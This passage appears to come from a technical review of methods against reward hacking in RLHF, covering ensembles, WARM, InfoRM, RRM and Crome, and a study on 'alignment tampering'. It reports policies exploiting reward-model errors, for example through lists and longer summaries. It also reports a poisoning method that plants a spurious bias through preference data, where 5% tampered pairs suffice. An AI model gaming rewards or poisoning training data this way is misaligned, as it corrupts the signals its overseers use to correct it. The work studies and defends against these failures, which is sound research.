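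The best ensembles combined reward models pretrained with different seeds. The team used best-of-N to pick summaries and compared them with the starting policy's summaries. The picked summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained with different seeds. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, but PaLM 2, a separate AI judge, also favoured the ensembles.

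RLHF still exploited mistakes shared by every reward model in the ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble's scores, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Counting lists in the preference data would not have predicted this. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that on answers so far from the preference data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction and therefore agree.

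Bukharin and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier studies that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. Some later variants reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025) mainly reduce the computing resources ensembles need, for example by letting the members share most of one network.

### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the cost of running several reward models by merging them into one:

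1. Start from a single pretrained language model.
2. Train several reward models on the same preference data, varying the order of the examples, the learning rate and other settings.
3. Average each weight across the models and use the result as one reward model.

WARM can average the weights of its reward models because they share their pretraining and remain similar enough to merge. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, so WARM can't combine models with different pretraining, even though those models made the best ensembles.

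The method is mainly a defence against noisy labels. Annotators often disagree, and in the InstructGPT project they agreed only 72.6% of the time. Each training run memorises some of the wrong labels in its own way. According to Ramé and colleagues, averaging the weights preserves what all the runs learned and dilutes anything learned by only one, whereas averaging the scores keeps the memorised mistakes.

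In summarisation experiments, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Merging more reward models, up to ten, also let the policy train for longer before it started getting worse. But if all the merged models learned the same bias from the data, WARM will preserve it.

### Compressing what the reward model sees

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit how much information about an answer can reach the score. Their reward model maximises

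fit to annotators' choices − β × information kept about the answer,

where β is the price of information. The model represents each answer as a set of bell curves, draws a random value from each curve, and calculates the score from those values. A curve that had mean 0 and variance 1 for every answer would carry no information, so training charges for any departure from that shape. Moving a curve's centre to m, for instance, costs β × m²/2. A feature survives only if it improves the fit by more than it costs.

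Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a simulation where a larger reward model replaced human annotators, and they reversed 25% of its choices. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's true reward eventually fell while its measured score kept rising, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising.

Developers can also use InfoRM to detect reward hacking without a list of biases. When a policy began to exploit the reward model, many of its answers became outliers in the compressed representation. Developers could stop training at that point without knowing which feature the policy was exploiting.

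InfoRM's weakness is that it defines relevance by what helps predict annotators' choices. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the objective favors keeping it. Length is also simple to represent, so compression might discard subtle signs of quality before it discards length. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), keeps the same objective.

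A recent successor has a similar problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second network tries to predict annotators' choices from the other part, and training changes the representation to make that network fail. This pushes anything that predicts the choices, whether quality or a bias that annotators share, into the part that determines the score. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better policies on maths and dialogue. They argue that developers can't anticipate every feature a policy might exploit, but their bias tests cover length and sycophancy, both well known.

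### Mixing in answers to other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, change the preference data instead. Both answers in an ordinary pair address the prompt, so a reward model can learn to compare them without paying much attention to it. If 80% of the preferred answers are longer, counting words gives 80% accuracy. RRM adds pairs that include answers to other prompts and labels them by two rules:

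- An answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt.
- Two answers to different prompts tie.

Suppose annotators compared two answers to "How do I boil an egg?" and preferred the one with bold text. They also preferred a bold answer to a plain one for a question about tides. RRM presents all of these pairs with the egg prompt:

| Pair | Label | Outcome for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| Bold egg answer, plain egg answer | Bold egg answer wins | Wins |
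| Bold egg answer, bold tides answer | Bold egg answer wins | No difference |
| Bold egg answer, plain tides answer | Bold egg answer wins | Wins |
| Plain egg answer, bold tides answer | Plain egg answer wins | Loses |
| Plain egg answer, plain tides answer | Plain egg answer wins | No difference |
| Bold tides answer, plain tides answer | Tie | Ties |

RRM borrows answers from two other prompts, which gives 14 new pairs for each original one. If annotators preferred a bold answer to a plain one for all three prompts, nine of the 15 pairs contain one bold answer and one plain one. The bold answer wins three of these, loses two and ties four. Bold text predicted the annotators' choices perfectly in the original data, but it is close to useless in the mixed data. The same happens to any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including features that nobody has noticed.

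To limit the amount of data, Liu and colleagues took half of the new pairs at random and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 20 percentage points.

RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. As mentioned earlier, RRM also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33% to 52%. In the same comparison, a reward model corrected only for length reached 48%, so removing that one well-known bias may account for much of the gain. However, the length correction lowered the ordinary win rate from 41% to 37%, while RRM raised it to 43%.

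Liu and colleagues also planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then inserted the phrase into some of the best-of-N candidates. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did, although nothing in its design refers to the phrase. The test still favours RRM, because a fixed opening doesn't depend on the prompt, which makes it the kind of feature RRM targets.

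A reward model can fit the mixed data and keep its bias by applying it only to answers that address the prompt. In the egg example, it could give 3 points to any answer about eggs, a fourth point if that answer is bold, and none to answers about tides. These scores match every label in the table. RRM therefore depends on it being easier for training to remove the bonus for bold than to make it conditional.

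Some biases also make sense only in relation to a prompt. An answer that agrees with a user's false claim is sycophantic, but next to a different prompt it is off topic, so mixing gives no information about the preference for agreement. RRM's labels can also be wrong, because the first rule relies on even rejected answers being acceptable. Some are dangerous, and an irrelevant answer would be better.

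### Naming what should matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, list the features that should affect the score instead of those that should not. Their method, Crome, assumes that the first list is short and stable, while the second is long and mostly unknown. It has three main steps:

1. A language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
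2. It rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse and changes as little else as possible. The better version wins.
3. Crome pairs some of the original and rewritten answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

The third step deals with features that change along with quality. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, the reward model could learn to reward length. When the answer is paired with an unrelated question, neither clarity nor length should raise its reward.

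Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in what the reward model learns depends only weakly on the number of irrelevant features. One term in their bound on this error grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so going from a thousand irrelevant features to a million increases the term by about 40%. The proof assumes that changing a relevant feature never changes an irrelevant one, which is not true in the example of clarity and length.

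The Crome paper compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with its own version of RRM, using three base models and two types of reward model. In all six combinations, RRM's average score on RewardBench was higher than the ordinary reward model's, by 1.3 to 12.5 points, and Crome's was higher than RRM's by a further 1.1 to 5.5. RRM's gains over the ordinary reward model support its original results on the same benchmark.

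The best evidence on unnamed biases comes from reWordBench, which alters prompts and answers in 23 ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was not trained on any of these alterations, but with one base model it beat the other methods on 21 of them. When a weaker language model did the rewriting, Crome did best on 18, and its average accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the ordinary reward model. Crome's accuracy was still about a fifth lower than on the unaltered benchmark.

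RRM did less well in best-of-N selection, where each reward model picked the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 rated Crome's pick above the ordinary reward model's 45% of the time and below it 22% of the time. The figures were almost identical when Crome's picks were compared with RRM's. RRM's higher benchmark scores evidently didn't lead to better picks here, although RRM was trained on less data than in the original study.

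Crome can fail if the language model leaves something important off its list. If the list includes accuracy and clarity but not honest uncertainty, none of the rewritten pairs will show that a necessary caveat makes an answer better. The reward model will then learn about caveats mostly from the original annotators, who may have disliked them. The rewriting can also introduce a bias if the language model adds headings to make an answer clearer. The ties in step 3 should reduce this bias, but they leave the same loophole as RRM, since the reward model can ignore headings on answers that don't fit the question and still reward them on answers that do.

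### A bias that came with better answers

*Alignment Tampering*, published in May 2026, describes a harder test of InfoRM, WARM and RRM. The researchers trained a policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to write two kinds of answer about equally often when a prompt contained the words "can you". The helpful, safe answers kept mentioning "AI", which had no bearing on their quality, while the unhelpful or harmful ones didn't mention it.

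The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, so the imbalance did not come from a preference for the word itself. Human annotators who compared the same kinds of answers produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%.

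The researchers trained four reward models on these data and tested them on 1,000 pairs of similar answers, one with the word and one without. They then used each reward model to train the policy with PPO.

| Reward model | Prefers the answer with "AI" | Average bonus for "AI" | Standard deviation of scores | Highest share of policy's answers with "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 0.61 | 1.68 | 100% |
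| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 0.64 | 0.97 | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.27 | 1.75 | 67% |

All four favoured the word, and WARM favoured it most consistently. The average bonus was nearly the same for WARM, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model, but WARM's scores varied least, so the bonus probably decided more of its comparisons. This would be expected if averaging removes the differences between training runs but leaves a bias they all share.

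RRM reduced the bias most. In 10.3% of the pairs in its mixed data, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't. The reverse was true in 4.1%, making the ratio 2.5 to 1, compared with more than 300 to 1 before mixing.

The policies trained with InfoRM and RRM used the word less than the WARM policy, but they also improved less. GPT-4.1 preferred their answers to the starting policy's at most 64% and 70% of the time, respectively, compared with over 90% for WARM. These two policies may have used the word less mainly because training had changed them less. InfoRM showed a stronger bias than the ordinary reward model in the paired test, yet its policy used the word less. As Lamparth and colleagues' theorems imply, a test on fixed answers doesn't determine what a trained policy will do.

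Replacing the reward model with an unbiased one did not solve the problem. The public reward models mentioned earlier preferred the answer without "AI" in 70 to 87% of similar pairs, but using them for best-of-N on this policy still made the word more common. One of them, Skywork-V2-8B, gave the policy's answers an average score of −6.3 if they mentioned AI and −37.4 if they did not, because most of the answers that did not mention it were bad.

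Suppose an evaluator subtracts one point for the word and adds ten for useful content. If the policy almost never writes a useful answer without the word, the evaluator will keep choosing answers that contain it. An evaluator that measured true reward perfectly would do the same. The covariance formula in the first section covers this case. When the researchers made answers with and without the word about equally good, selection no longer made the word more common.

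The researchers built this link between quality and the word deliberately, and they leave open whether anything similar arises in normal training. The link was also far stronger than those in ordinary preference data. In the Skywork collection, annotators preferred the answer with a list about twice as often as the one without, so there were many examples where the answer with a list was rejected. Even in the version of the experiment that the researchers call weak, the imbalance was 34 to 1. In that version, selecting the best of 16 answers with an ordinary reward model raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%. For milder biases, the results on reWordBench are probably a better guide to what RRM and Crome can do.

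A small amount of tampered data can bias a reward model. When pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned AI made up 5% of an otherwise untampered data set, an ordinary reward model trained on it amplified the word about as much as one trained on the tampered data alone. The bias can also pass to other policies. In PPO training with reward models based on the tampered data, a Qwen3-4B policy that didn't have the bias to begin with went from mentioning AI in 10% of its answers to 21%, and a small Llama policy went from 11% to 15%.

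The data used with InfoRM, WARM and RRM contained almost no cases where an answer mentioning AI lost to a better answer that didn't mention it. Crome could add cases where an answer mentioning AI loses, by making a good answer less accurate, keeping the mention of AI, and ranking the original higher. This would at least train the reward model not to treat mentioning AI as making up for an error. *Alignment Tampering* did not include Crome or score ensembles in its comparison.
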